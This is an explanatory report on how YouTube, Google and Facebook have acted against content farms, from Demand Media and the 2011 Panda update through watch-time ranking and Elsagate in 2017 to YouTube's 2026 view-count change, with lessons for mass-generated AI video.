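# Past Crackdowns on Video Content Farms and Their Lessons for Mass-Generated Video

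## What is a video content farm, and how do platforms promote, pay and punish one?

A content farm is an operation that publishes many low-cost items to win promotion and advertising money, with little regard for their value to the audience. Content farms predate generative AI. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes how Demand Media used software around 2009 to find search terms for which advertisers paid high prices. The company paid freelance writers 15 to 20 dollars for each piece matching those terms, and published more than four thousand articles and videos a day.

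Video farms make money the same way, but they depend less on what people search for. On YouTube and similar platforms, software called a recommender system chooses and ranks the videos each viewer sees. Since about 2011, platforms have tried to drive farms out by changing rankings, removing channels, cutting payments and tightening the rules for children's videos, with mixed results. YouTube's record is the longest and best documented. Generative tools have since made videos almost free to produce, and it is unclear which of the old measures still work.

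### Farms, spam, studios and propaganda

Ordinary spam deceives people or fakes activity. YouTube's *Spam Policy* lists examples such as accounts that trade subscriptions, identical comments under hundreds of videos, and a ten-second clip that promises a free film and leads to malware. A content farm doesn't need to do either, because it earns its income from real people watching its videos.

A legitimate studio can also publish at high volume, with the same characters and opening jingle in every video. YouTube's payment rules allow a series to follow one pattern as long as the substance of each video differs materially from the last. An alphabet series with an episode for each letter would presumably qualify, while twenty-six copies of one song with differently coloured buses would not. Much ordinary preschool entertainment, which has always relied on repetition, falls between these examples.

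Disinformation networks also post in bulk, but they do it for influence. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) reports a test for telling them apart from content farms, which Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations, offered at a Columbia University meeting. The operator's identity is critical in a state-linked campaign but hardly matters for a content farm, which exists only to make videos that earn more than they cost. So if learning who runs a channel would change one's assessment of the threat, the channel is probably not a content farm.

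DiResta's test is better at classifying operators than at classifying the consequences of their videos. In late 2025 a 17-year-old in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, was posting AI-generated clips of raining whales and a man turning into a snake to see what would catch on. He moved on to fake breaking news, and his video of a fabricated coup in France passed 12 million views on Facebook, drew a protest from President Macron and earned him €7. He was a content farmer by DiResta's test, but the French government had reason to see the matter differently.

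### One nursery-rhyme channel, step by step

The operator of a hypothetical channel called Button Rhymes takes an old tune that nobody owns, sets it to a cartoon bus and uploads the result. On upload, YouTube requires the operator to declare whether the video is "made for kids", a label that limits data collection, advertising and some features. The title borrows a word or two from a famous children's brand, but small children rarely type searches, so the operator mainly wants the video to play automatically after another one. YouTube's main signal for suggesting the next video is the one a person is watching, so the best spot for Button Rhymes is right after a popular nursery rhyme.

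The platform then tests the video. Zou and Xu describe a series of pools in which the platform shows a newcomer's video to about a hundred people, then to about five hundred if it does better than similar videos, and so on upwards (the numbers are illustrative). PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* covers a September 2026 interview in which Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, described the process differently. According to Beaupré, the system builds a fresh ranking for each viewer when they open the app and learns separately how different audiences respond, so a video can still succeed after a weak first hour with subscribers. He said the showings stop if no interested audience emerges, but he offered no supporting data. In both accounts, a farm's upload gets some trial showings, and viewers' responses determine whether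 it gets more.

Engineers at Google have published part of the mechanics. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, describe a filter for new items on a large short-video service. For each new video the system keeps a running estimate of the share of showings that satisfy the viewer:

μ = (α₀ + N₊) / (α₀ + β₀ + N)

Here N is the number of showings, N₊ is the number that satisfied the viewer, and α₀ and β₀ are the system's assumptions before any data arrive. The system also tracks the uncertainty of the estimate, σ, which shrinks as showings accumulate. It withholds the video from any viewer whose predicted chance of satisfaction is below μ − 2σ. If α₀ and β₀ are both 1, then after 8 satisfied viewers out of 20, μ is about 0.41 and the cut-off is about 0.20, so nearly anyone might still see the video. After 120 out of 300, μ has barely changed,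 but the cut-off has risen to about 0.34, so the system withholds the video from more viewers. In a live experiment, the filter reduced trial showings by 20 percent and increased the number of recommendable videos by 10 percent.

This is good engineering, and it works as well for Button Rhymes as for anyone else. The formula has no term for effort, originality or truth. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) makes the general point that platforms reward equal attention equally, however the work was made. The signals YouTube lists are clicks, average viewing time, likes, dislikes and surveys, which don't help much with this audience. Two-year-olds don't fill in surveys, so viewing time probably provides most of the information.

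YouTube tells creators that it uses fresh performance data for each video, so one flop need not hold a channel back, although a steady run of unwanted videos can. The operator therefore posts dozens of variants and copies whichever does well. Jo Jo Funland, a children's channel in Weedon and colleagues' report, has produced up to 50 new videos a day.

The channel earns nothing until it is accepted into the YouTube Partner Program, which gives channels a share of advertising and subscription income. YouTube requires 1,000 subscribers plus either 4,000 hours of public viewing in twelve months or 10 million views of Shorts, its short vertical videos, in ninety days. If the average viewer stays for two minutes, 4,000 hours takes 120,000 views, which a single successful song could supply. YouTube will double the viewing thresholds for new applicants on February 1, 2027. Once a channel applies,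 automated systems and human reviewers assess it as a whole, typically within about a month. YouTube says the program has more than 3 million creators.

Once the channel is admitted, YouTube pays it 55 percent of the net advertising revenue from long videos. Weedon and colleagues cite reported advertising rates of about $1 per thousand views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States. At those rates, the channel's revenue per thousand views, after YouTube's share, would be about 55 cents in Pakistan and $2.75 to $3.85 in the United States. A nursery-rhyme channel probably earns less because of the limits on advertising around made-for-kids videos. The gap between countries explains why so many farms operate where living costs are low and target American viewers.

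In the last step, the operator copies a successful format to new sister channels, running the same songs with a duck in place of the bus. Each new channel is another chance at promotion and a backup if the original is lost. A group of channels that appear to share an operator or a script is called a cluster. Some operators take over a channel that already has subscribers instead of starting a new one. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of repurposed YouTube accounts, lists the advantages as a ready audience, an appearance of legitimacy and possibly better treatment by the recommender system.

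### The sanctions, from mildest to most severe

YouTube has six main ways to act against such a channel.

| Sanction | What YouTube does | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced recommendation | Suggests the video less often on the homepage and in "Up next" | Reach; the video stays up and can still earn |
| Age restriction | Hides the video from under-18s and signed-out viewers, and blocks playback on most other sites | Young and casual viewers; advertising may continue |
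| Exclusion from YouTube Kids | Keeps the video or channel out of the separate, filtered children's app | The app's audience; the main site is unaffected |
| Demonetization | Stops a video or channel from earning while leaving it online; may also withhold past earnings | Income |
| Video removal | Takes the video down and may issue a warning or a strike | The video and its future income; three strikes in 90 days can end the channel |
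| Channel termination | Closes the channel | Catalogue, subscribers and possibly unpaid earnings |

The order reflects how much of the channel survives, which may not match how much a penalty hurts a particular operator. An age restriction is a nuisance for most creators, but it would be close to fatal for Button Rhymes, because YouTube's *Age-restricted content* rules would bar its intended viewers from watching. If reviewers uphold one parent's report, the video disappears from the children's app for every family, according to PPC Land's *YouTube Kids content filtering explained*.

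Demonetization matters so much in the history of farms because it reduces the incentive to run one. It doesn't protect the children watching, since the videos stay in circulation, and YouTube reserves the right to run ads on channels outside the program without sharing the revenue. Termination hurts operators with a single channel most. YouTube forbids operators to open or use other channels to get around a penalty and may terminate all their channels if they do, but it can enforce this rule only if it recognises that the channels belong to the same operator.

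### Why most farm videos break no content rule

YouTube's Community Guidelines, which decide what may stay on the site, mostly concern harms such as violence, sexual material, dangerous acts and fraud. A dull cartoon doesn't break them. YouTube also publishes quality principles for children's videos, which count against clips that are confusing, sensational or falsely educational. YouTube's *Best practices for kids & family content* presents these principles as a supplement to the Community Guidelines. A channel that falls short of them loses money or its place in the children's app, but that alone does not get a video removed.

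However, YouTube's spam policy, as it stood in July 2026, forbade using automated tools to mass-produce similar videos with minimal changes, and it covered coordinated networks of channels. A farm that floods the site with near-duplicates therefore breaks a rule, and YouTube may demonetize or terminate it. The violation is hard to prove because any one Button Rhymes video looks harmless, and the problem is visible only in the resemblance among hundreds of them, perhaps spread over a dozen channels. YouTube concedes that its reviewers cannot check every video when they assess a channel for payment. They may look at its main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and its titles and thumbnails. An operator who varies the songs a little more, or divides them among more channels, moves closer to what the policy permits. Trust-and-safety staff call such material "non-violative", and organised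 spammers produce it on purpose.

### AI slop, a term without an agreed meaning

Much of this output is now called AI slop. A working description is mass-produced, low-effort AI-generated content made to attract engagement. The Columbia meeting, held in March 2026 with 20 people from technology companies, universities, journalism and advocacy groups, did not settle on a definition, and Weedon and colleagues report that the most stubborn disagreements were more about concepts than facts.

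Some participants wanted a neutral word because audiences value some of what critics call slop. They cited Italian Brainrot, a deliberately absurd family of memes with characters such as a ballerina whose head is a cappuccino cup, and AI-generated satire in countries where open criticism is dangerous. Others thought the term would be useless if it didn't express disapproval. Participants also disagreed about whether slop is a property of a single video, an account's behaviour or the whole system that ranks videos and pays creators, and about whether the term covers content outside algorithmic feeds, such as padded office memos. One breakout group drew a "Slop Funnel", with benign creative work at one end, scams and child abuse imagery at the other, and slop in the middle, where moderation rules are least effective.

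Studies have not settled what counts as slop either. Researchers at Northeastern University found that professional editors' judgments of slop were subjective, though consistently related to usefulness, accuracy and style, and that automated tools failed to reproduce them. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments about slop. Most complained of defects or of feeds full of "content farm" output, but a minority enjoyed it, and the paper's definition includes the term "audience-contested". The sample came partly from forums that mock AI failures, so it probably understates how much people enjoy slop.

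Weedon and colleagues think the vagueness of "slop" matters, and they cite "fake news" as a warning. That phrase first described fabricated stories, then became a partisan weapon. "Misinformation" then stretched to cover everything from coordinated deception to ordinary disagreement, which supported some useful research and policy but also fed accusations of censorship and bias. If "slop" comes to mean spam, automation, political messaging and bad taste all at once, a platform that acts against it will likewise be accused of acting arbitrarily. They also see a risk in excessive caution, since the effects of slop may worsen while platforms hesitate.

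Content farms are a safer category for enforcement than slop, because a platform can observe volume, repetition and earnings without judging taste. The two categories only partly overlap. Demand Media's content farm relied on human freelancers, while a hobbyist who posts one badly generated cat video has made slop but isn't running a content farm. Using AI does not in itself break YouTube's rules, and disclosing it does not reduce a creator's reach or eligibility for payment.

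## What happened when platforms changed what their ranking rewards?

Most farm videos break no content rule, so the obvious remedy is to stop promoting them. Platforms have tried this repeatedly and met the same difficulty each time. Nobody can directly measure whether a video was worth watching, so engineers rank by something they can count, such as clicks or minutes watched, which usually tracks quality. Once income depends on that count, operators look for cheaper ways to raise it than making better videos. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control.

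### Google's Panda update and the text farms, 2011

Text farms exploited the way search engines matched pages to the words people typed. Demand Media often commissioned several articles for nearly the same search. For example, its largest site, eHow, had multiple articles on how to spot a fake Rolex. When the company went public in January 2011, it had more than 7,000 writers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*.

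Google changed its ranking a month later. The update, nicknamed Panda after one of its engineers, lowered sites that copied others or added little of use, and raised sites with original research and reporting. Google said in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) that the update noticeably altered 11.8 percent of searches, at first only in the United States. In April, Google (2011) extended the update to all searches in English and began to consider which sites users had blocked, which altered about 2 percent more American searches. In most other languages, the update typically altered 6 to 9 percent of searches, as Google reported in *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

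These percentages come from Google and measure how many searches changed, not how much farm material disappeared. Google's closest thing to a test was a comparison with data from a browser extension that let people block sites they disliked. Panda affected 84 percent of the several dozen sites that users blocked most. Google hadn't used the extension's data to build the February update, so the overlap is some evidence that Panda demoted sites people disliked. But the extension was a week old, its early users were not typical searchers, and Google ran the comparison itself. Google published no figure for good sites that Panda demoted by mistake.

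Estimates of the damage to Demand Media vary. After the February round, an executive said the company had seen no material net effect on its content business, Netimperative reported. After the April round, the search consultancy Sistrix estimated that eHow's visibility in Google had fallen by 66 percent in two months, which the company disputed in Adweek's *Demand Media*. Demand Media later reported a 20 percent drop in search referrals, according to Fortune (2011). The measurement firm comScore counted 75.5 million visitors to eHow in January 2011 and just under 57 million in July, a loss of about a quarter. The comScore count is probably the best guide, because an index of search positions can fall much further than a site's audience.

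Demand Media's share price fell from $24.57 in March to $5.62 by October. Although Panda had hurt its flagship site, the company's 2011 revenue rose 28 percent to a record $324.9 million, and page views across its sites rose 26 percent, according to company results reported in *Demand Media sees record revenue and page views* (2012).

The company responded to the update by deleting thousands of redundant articles, requiring writers to know their subjects and halving its spending on cheap how-to pieces. It also moved money into semi-professional videos and into humour that people would share on Facebook, where Google's search ranking mattered less. So the update improved what the farm published and pushed some of its effort elsewhere.

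eHow's audience recovered to 61.3 million by January 2012, but the recovery didn't last. comScore's count of its American visitors fell from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. Google had kept changing its ranking in the meantime, and in 2013 the company lost more search traffic than in either of the two years before. About half of eHow's visits still came from Google that year. A single update gave the farm time to adapt, but a series of them from a gatekeeper it couldn't do without was much harder to survive.

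### From clicks to minutes on YouTube, 2012

Until early 2012, YouTube chose its suggested videos largely by the number of clicks they received, which rewarded the most appealing thumbnails. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering director, gave WNYC Studios the example of a thumbnail of a boxing knockout on a video of a man talking about the fight.

The so-called reply girls used this trick systematically. According to The Daily Dot, they posted videos as responses to popular ones, copied the tags so that YouTube's software would treat the two as related, and showed their cleavage in the thumbnails. Each video then appeared in the column of suggestions beside a popular one. Its content hardly mattered, because the click had already counted by the time the viewer saw it.

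In March 2012 YouTube began ranking suggestions by how long people watched. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the old method to recommending television programmes by how many people had flicked past them. In October YouTube made the same change to its search results and reported that experiments had produced "less clicking, more watching".

Google's engineers later published a version of the method. Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described a model that gives each click a weight equal to the minutes of viewing that followed. Its output is close to the expected viewing time for each showing:

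expected minutes per showing = chance of a click × average minutes watched after a click

Three invented videos show the difference this makes.

| Video | People who click, per 100 shown it | Average minutes watched | Minutes per 100 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply-girl video | 12 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Honest four-minute reply | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| One-hour nursery-rhyme compilation | 3 | 25 | 75 |

Switching the ranking from clicks to minutes watched moves the reply girl's video from first to last of the three, and the compilation from last to first.

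Alejandra Gaitan, the best-known reply girl, tested the new system for two weeks. She told The Daily Dot that her videos still reached the sidebar but stayed there for one to five hours, down from a day or two. That cut of roughly 80 percent or more reduced her income. This is one person's experience, however, and YouTube had labelled the reply girls as spam around the same time, so the ranking change may not be the only cause.

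YouTube's views dropped 20 percent immediately when watch time entered the recommendations, Goodrow (2021) recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system*. Figures in Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* show average viewing per video rising from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95 minutes, while total views and total time on the site fell. The fall in total time was brief. YouTube told Business Insider, for *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, that watch time had since grown by 50 percent a year. Smartphones, faster connections and autoplay also spread in those years, so the growth doesn't prove that viewers were getting better videos.

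YouTube also had a commercial reason for the choice, since it wanted people to spend more time watching its videos. In explaining the decision, it pointed out that viewers watched 4 billion hours a month, but that the average household spent several hours a day watching television.

Ranking by watch time defeated the half-minute trick, but operators responded by making videos longer and posting them more often. According to Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads*, the years of watch-time ranking seemed to favour corporate media companies and others with the resources to publish a long video every day, while some individual creators struggled to keep pace.

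### Did watch time favour long, repetitive children's videos?

Critics often blame the 2012 change for the hour-long nursery compilations that fill children's YouTube, and for the conditions that led to the 2017 scandal over disturbing children's videos. The evidence that the change made videos longer is much better than the evidence that it shaped children's content.

A model that predicts minutes will tend to rank long videos higher even when viewers like them no better, since a person can't spend twenty minutes on a three-minute song. Zhan, Pei and colleagues studied this problem on the Chinese video app Kuaishou in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022). They compared each video only with others of similar length, so a short clip that people watched to the end could outrank a long one they left halfway. The need for this correction ten years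 after YouTube's switch suggests that the bias doesn't disappear by itself.

Outside researchers have seen a similar pattern on YouTube. For the Pew Research Center's *Many Turn to YouTube for Children's Content, News, How-To Lessons*, Smith, Toor and van Kessel (2018) ran a program that started from videos on popular English-language channels and followed YouTube's suggestions at random. The starting videos averaged about nine and a half minutes, and after a few steps the suggested ones averaged nearly fifteen. The program had no viewing history, so a real child's suggestions could have differed.

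Repetition lets operators make long videos with little extra work. An operator with twelve bus songs can join them into an hour-long video, then shuffle the order and publish another. Such a video would rank lower with an adult audience, because bored adults leave and the average viewing time falls. But toddlers ask for the same song again, and a parent cooking dinner isn't there to press stop. Watch time is therefore a poorer guide to quality for small children than for anyone else on the site, even though quality matters most for them.

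This makes it plausible that the 2012 change caused the growth of such videos, but doesn't establish it. That would take figures on the length and share of children's videos before and after March 2012, compared with other kinds. Advertising rules and autoplay could also explain the growth. YouTube allowed advertising breaks in the middle of a video only if it ran for at least ten minutes, a threshold it lowered to eight in 2020, so operators had a reason to stretch videos regardless of the ranking. Autoplay, which YouTube made standard in 2015, let one video run into the next without a click. Watch time, the advertising rules and autoplay probably all favoured long children's videos.

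### Asking viewers whether the time was well spent

YouTube addressed the weakness of watch time by surveying viewers. It asks some of them to rate a video from one to five stars, and Goodrow explained that only videos with four or five stars count towards what the company calls "valued watchtime". Few viewers fill in the surveys, so YouTube trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded.

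*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system at Google that predicts engagement, such as clicks and time watched, separately from satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. The system combines these predictions into one score, using weights that engineers tune by hand. How much a farm's ranking suffers when it disappoints viewers therefore depends on weights that the company doesn't publish.

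Surveys are harder to game than clicks or minutes. An operator can't see the answers, can't buy them easily and can't tell which viewers YouTube will ask. But a model predicts most of the scores from behaviour and features of the video, which operators can influence. YouTube hasn't published any measurement of how surveys changed the reach of farms. Surveys probably help little against nursery channels, whose viewers don't answer them.

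### Facebook's demotions of clickbait and engagement bait

Facebook had the same problem with links. Publishers had learned to write headlines that withheld the fact readers wanted, and each click raised the post in other people's feeds. In August 2014 Facebook announced that it would measure how long people stayed away after clicking, since a reader who came straight back had presumably been disappointed. It also compared clicks with comments and shares, reasoning that people rarely discuss an article that turned out to be empty. The company justified the change with a survey in which people preferred informative headlines 80 percent of the time.

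Publishers adapted, so in 2016 Facebook tried classifying the headlines themselves. A team marked which of tens of thousands of headlines withheld information or exaggerated, then trained software to recognise phrases typical of them, much as an email filter recognises spam. Facebook penalised the page or website behind the posts, so an operator couldn't escape the penalty by deleting one bad headline.

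By then many pages had moved on to asking for engagement outright, with posts that told readers to like for one answer and share for another. Facebook called this engagement bait and began to demote it in December 2017, after staff had categorised hundreds of thousands of examples. A month later it announced a new ranking that gave more weight to comments and conversations between people. Pages now had more reason to provoke comments, although asking for them could get a post demoted. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents in which staff warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew reactions.

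Facebook published a lot about its methods but little about their effects on farms. *Troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month on Facebook* (Hao, 2021) describes the most telling evidence, a leaked internal report that Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at the company, wrote in October 2019. Operators based largely in Kosovo and North Macedonia were running about 15,000 pages with mostly American audiences. Three-quarters of the people they reached had never followed any of the pages, so Facebook's ranking was supplying most of their audience. The farms mostly reposted material that had already gone viral elsewhere. A filter for baiting phrases doesn't catch such posts, and a ranking that rewards signs of popularity is bound to promote them.

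Reach is a generous measure because it counts anyone who saw a single post in a month, but five years of demotions had clearly not driven the farms off Facebook.

### YouTube's borderline videos, 2019

In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or that could misinform people in harmful ways. It gave the examples of fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat, and false accounts of the September 11 attacks. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still find them by searching or subscribing. YouTube estimated that the change would affect less than 1 percent of its videos.

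Here the ranking signal was a judgment of each video's content. Human evaluators rated videos against written guidelines, with up to nine opinions on each, and YouTube trained software to extend their ratings to the rest. By June 2019, YouTube was reporting that US views of such material from recommendations had fallen by more than 50 percent. In December it reported that US watch time of this material from recommendations to people who didn't subscribe to the channel had fallen by an average of 70 percent. That drop is large, but YouTube chose the category, the classifier and which viewers to leave out.

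Outside audits found a smaller effect than YouTube reported. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*, collected about 8 million suggestions over fifteen months, starting from more than a thousand news and information channels, and used their own classifier to identify conspiracy videos. Suggestions of conspiracy videos fell by about 70 percent in the first months, close to YouTube's figure, then rose again, ending about 40 percent below their level at the time of the announcement. Flat-earth and September 11 videos almost vanished from the suggestions, while videos about aliens building the pyramids kept appearing. They collected the suggestions without an account, so they missed whatever YouTube showed to people interested in the subject.

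Other studies looked at viewers with a watch history. In *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms* (2020), Hussein, Juneja and Mitra had automated accounts watch conspiracy videos and found that YouTube then suggested more of them on every topic tested except vaccines. In *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of about 1,200 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already subscribed to similar channels, and YouTube seldom recommended the videos to anyone else. This is consistent with a policy that exempted subscribers, but the study has no data from before 2019 for comparison.

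Among the ranking measures, the 2019 change has the strongest evidence of success, and it worked because its target was narrow. Evaluators could recognise a flat-earth video by the speaker's claims, so making the video longer or improving its thumbnail didn't help. A nursery rhyme with a cartoon bus contains no claim to evaluate, so to use the method against farms, a platform would need written guidelines for judging when a harmless video is worthless, and raters would have to agree far more than people do about slop.

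### The new view count, August 2026

On August 24, 2026, YouTube began counting a view from the first frame of playback in every format. Until then, a viewer had to stay for 30 seconds to count in the public figure, according to *YouTube is changing how it counts views* (Hutchinson, 2026), although YouTube's spokesman would say only that it took "some amount of seconds". YouTube still keeps the old figure, now called an "engaged view", but no longer shows it to the public. A video now gains a view even if it starts playing only because someone's cursor rested on the thumbnail.

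Many creators thought the change would help slop, and Mendez reported in *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* that they feared a deluge of it. Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* added that YouTube depends on advertising, that every extra video is another place to put an advertisement, and that the new count rewards getting thumbnails clicked, which is what slop does best.

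The last step of that argument looks wrong. YouTube (2026) says that it counts clicks as before, with each click counting as both a view and an engaged view. The additional views come from automatic playback. YouTube also says that its recommendations and payment rules haven't changed, and that earnings still depend on engaged views. If so, a video's view count can double without bringing its operator any more recommendations or money from YouTube. Outsiders can't inspect the ranking to check this.

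The first outside measurement of the gap between views and engaged views came from the audience-measurement firm Podtrac, which used YouTube's data service to examine 84.2 million views of podcast channels on August 27 and 28. Rijo (2026) reports in *Podtrac says YouTube's new view count overstates podcast attention by 36%* that engaged views made up 64 percent of views of podcast episodes and 58 percent of views of other videos on the same channels. The gap may well be wider for videos that depend on automatic playback, since people usually choose a podcast on purpose. Podtrac had no comparable figures from before the change, and it didn't look at slop.

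Sponsors are more likely to lose out. Digiday's *The winners and losers of YouTube's view count and monetization overhaul* (2026) lists slop channels among the losers, on the grounds that their engaged views will be poor and brands won't pay for them. But some of Digiday's interviewees were less sure. Mustafa Aijaz of the media company SoaR worried that the public view count no longer separates a good creator from a well-packaged video, and said he would ask to see creators' full analytics before pitching those creators to advertisers. Nick Cicero, who runs the analytics company Mondo Metrics, pointed out that the price per thousand views can appear to fall overnight with no change in the audience. A farm could profit for a while by selling sponsorships to careless buyers.

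Creators of short videos may have more to fear from a payment rule that YouTube announced at about the same time. From February 2027, a channel must get 10 million Shorts views every 90 days to keep earning from Shorts. Jeff Bruno, an animator, called this an "insane requirement" to meet consistently. An animator who needs weeks for each short can miss the mark after one slow month, while an automated channel can post more.

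## What happened when disturbing videos for children spread on YouTube in 2017?

Most nursery-rhyme farms make videos that are merely dull, but from about 2014 some operators found that small children would also watch famous characters in frightening or fascinating situations, such as injections, pregnancies and attacks by monsters. The affair became known as Elsagate in 2017, after Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*, who appeared in many of the videos.

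Some of the videos showed cartoon characters trying to feed each other to alligators, or characters from the children's channel Nick Jr. in a strip club, according to Sophos News' *YouTube to crack down on inappropriate videos targeting kids* (2017). GBH (2017) reported that a mother found her three-year-old watching a video whose title said the puppies of the series *PAW Patrol* would pretend to die by suicide. Such videos reached children even through YouTube Kids, the app YouTube had built to keep such content out.

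The operators who could be traced ran ordinary content farms. The New York Times article *On YouTube Kids, Startling Videos Slip Past Filters* linked a channel called Super Zeus TV to a website registered in Ho Chi Minh City, where a man said that about 100 people worked on the videos. It also described Super Ares TV, whose sister channels, named after Hermes, Apollo and Hera, shared its fonts and animation style. Webs and Tiaras, run from near Quebec City, filmed adults dressed as Spider-Man and Elsa in sketches without dialogue, so viewers in any country could follow them.

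Amateur investigators on Reddit credibly identified the software behind some of the cartoons as CrazyTalk Animator, a commercial program, according to Boing Boing's *#Elsagate* (2017). Others on the forum believed the videos were part of a plot to groom children through hidden codes. Advertising money is a simpler explanation and fits the evidence better.

### How the videos got into YouTube Kids

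In *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, an essay published on November 6, 2017, the writer and artist James Bridle explained how titles helped the videos spread. When a format such as opening toy eggs became popular, operators packed its name into their titles along with nursery rhymes and famous brands. One title began "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs Kids Learn Colors" and went on to mention a finger song and nursery rhymes. It makes no sense to a reader, but each phrase made YouTube's software more likely to show the video in search results, in the sidebar or as the next video to play. Bridle counted at least 17 million versions of the finger song alone.

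The familiar characters reassured parents. On television, a programme with Peppa Pig in it comes from the company that makes Peppa Pig, so parents can judge it by the character. On YouTube, anyone could upload a video with a character that looked like her. Bridle searched for the episode in which Peppa visits the dentist and found a counterfeit on the first page of results. The dentist is kind in the real episode but more or less tortures her in the counterfeit.

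The Week's *Does 'Elsagate' prove YouTube is too big to control?* explained that nobody at YouTube screened videos before they entered the children's app, and that the app's autoplay chose the next video by shared keywords or similar audiences. A counterfeit with Peppa Pig's name in the title and an audience of Peppa's viewers could therefore easily follow a real episode.

YouTube's automatic filter had little information for telling disturbing videos from suitable ones. Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, later labelled 4,797 videos by hand and compared the two groups. Both used the same tags and had similar cartoon figures in their thumbnails. Among the Elsagate-related videos in the sample, 62.5 percent of those with "Elsa" in the title were disturbing, so a filter that blocked the name would also have caught many harmless videos. Disturbing videos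 had a higher proportion of likes, which Papadamou and colleagues took as a sign of manipulation.

Bridle suspected that bots accounted for many of the views. Tubefilter reported that others had largely debunked this theory, and suggested that people may have preferred it to the idea that real children had watched the videos billions of times.

### Why YouTube acted only in November

YouTube had several warnings about disturbing videos for children. Two child safety groups complained about such videos on the YouTube Kids app in 2015, according to Slashdot's *YouTube Kids App Still Showing Disturbing Videos*. The Guardian wrote about the channel Webs and Tiaras in June 2016, and the BBC wrote about counterfeit Peppa Pig videos in March 2017. In July 2017, Engadget's *Disturbing, fake YouTube shows fool kids for more clicks* covered a study of American, British and Brazilian videos with more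 than 37 billion views. The researchers found disturbing videos that looked just like ordinary children's programmes.

Montgomery's *YouTube Has Deleted Hundreds Of Thousands Of Disturbing Kids' Videos* reports that YouTube knew of the genre by September 2017, when a video producer complained. YouTube must have known earlier, because in June, five months before the scandal, it had barred ads from videos that showed family characters in violent or offensive situations. By late November it had removed ads from 3 million videos under that rule. The company had treated the problem as one for advertisers, and removing the ads left the videos online for children to find.

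YouTube left the videos up partly because many of them, like most farm videos, broke no content rule. Adults may watch tasteless jokes on YouTube, such as a cartoon of Peppa Pig drinking bleach. The harm came from the recommender system showing these videos to young children. YouTube also relied on viewers to report bad videos before its staff reviewed them, which works poorly when the viewers are too young to read.

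Malik Ducard, YouTube's head of family content, called the videos "the extreme needle in the haystack". According to Romper, he said that in the previous month YouTube had removed less than 0.005 percent of the millions of videos viewed in the app for being inappropriate. That percentage counts only the videos YouTube found and removed, so it would have been even lower if YouTube's filter had missed every bad video.

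In November 2017, the New York Times treated the scandal mainly as a failure of filtering that better moderation could fix. Bridle argued instead that a system that pays for children's attention, at a scale nobody can supervise, will keep producing such videos whether or not anyone intends to harm a child. The Next Web's *YouTube's child video cleanse is way too little, way too late* (2017) made the same argument more bluntly, saying that YouTube had helped cause the problem by taking a share of the revenue and promoting the videos with its own software. YouTube's next steps mostly treated the problem as one of filtering.

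### Toy Freaks and the five measures

YouTube's most visible step was to close Toy Freaks, a channel on which Greg Chism, a single father, filmed his two daughters in gross-out sketches. Bridle's essay had described videos of the children vomiting and in pain. Tubefilter's *YouTube Terminates Controversial Kids Channel With Over 8.5 Million Subscribers* reported on November 17 that the channel had more than 8.5 million subscribers and ranked 68th on the site. YouTube said it had recently tightened enforcement of its child endangerment rules and might remove such videos even when the uploader had not meant to break the rules. Chism said he appreciated the company's concern for his family. Prosecutors later decided not to charge him.

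Toy Freaks was an unusual symbol of Elsagate because it featured real children, had no counterfeit cartoons, and was run by a publicly known operator. The case shows how many different complaints the scandal included, which matters when interpreting YouTube's figures.

On November 22 Johanna Wright, a vice president at YouTube, announced five measures. As Wright, in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube*, set them out, YouTube would:

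- enforce its rules on endangering children more strictly, restrict videos to adults if they put family characters into mature situations, and use software to find suspect videos for human review;
- remove advertising from more of the videos that misused family characters;
- turn off all comments on videos of children that attracted sexual or predatory remarks;
- publish a guide for creators on making good videos for families;
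- consult more experts, and double the number of Trusted Flaggers, the outside people and groups whose reports it takes most seriously, in this area.

The age restriction helped the children's app most, because YouTube Kids excluded age-restricted videos by default. YouTube could keep a crude parody online for adults while removing it from the children's app, but only after a person or a program had identified the video.

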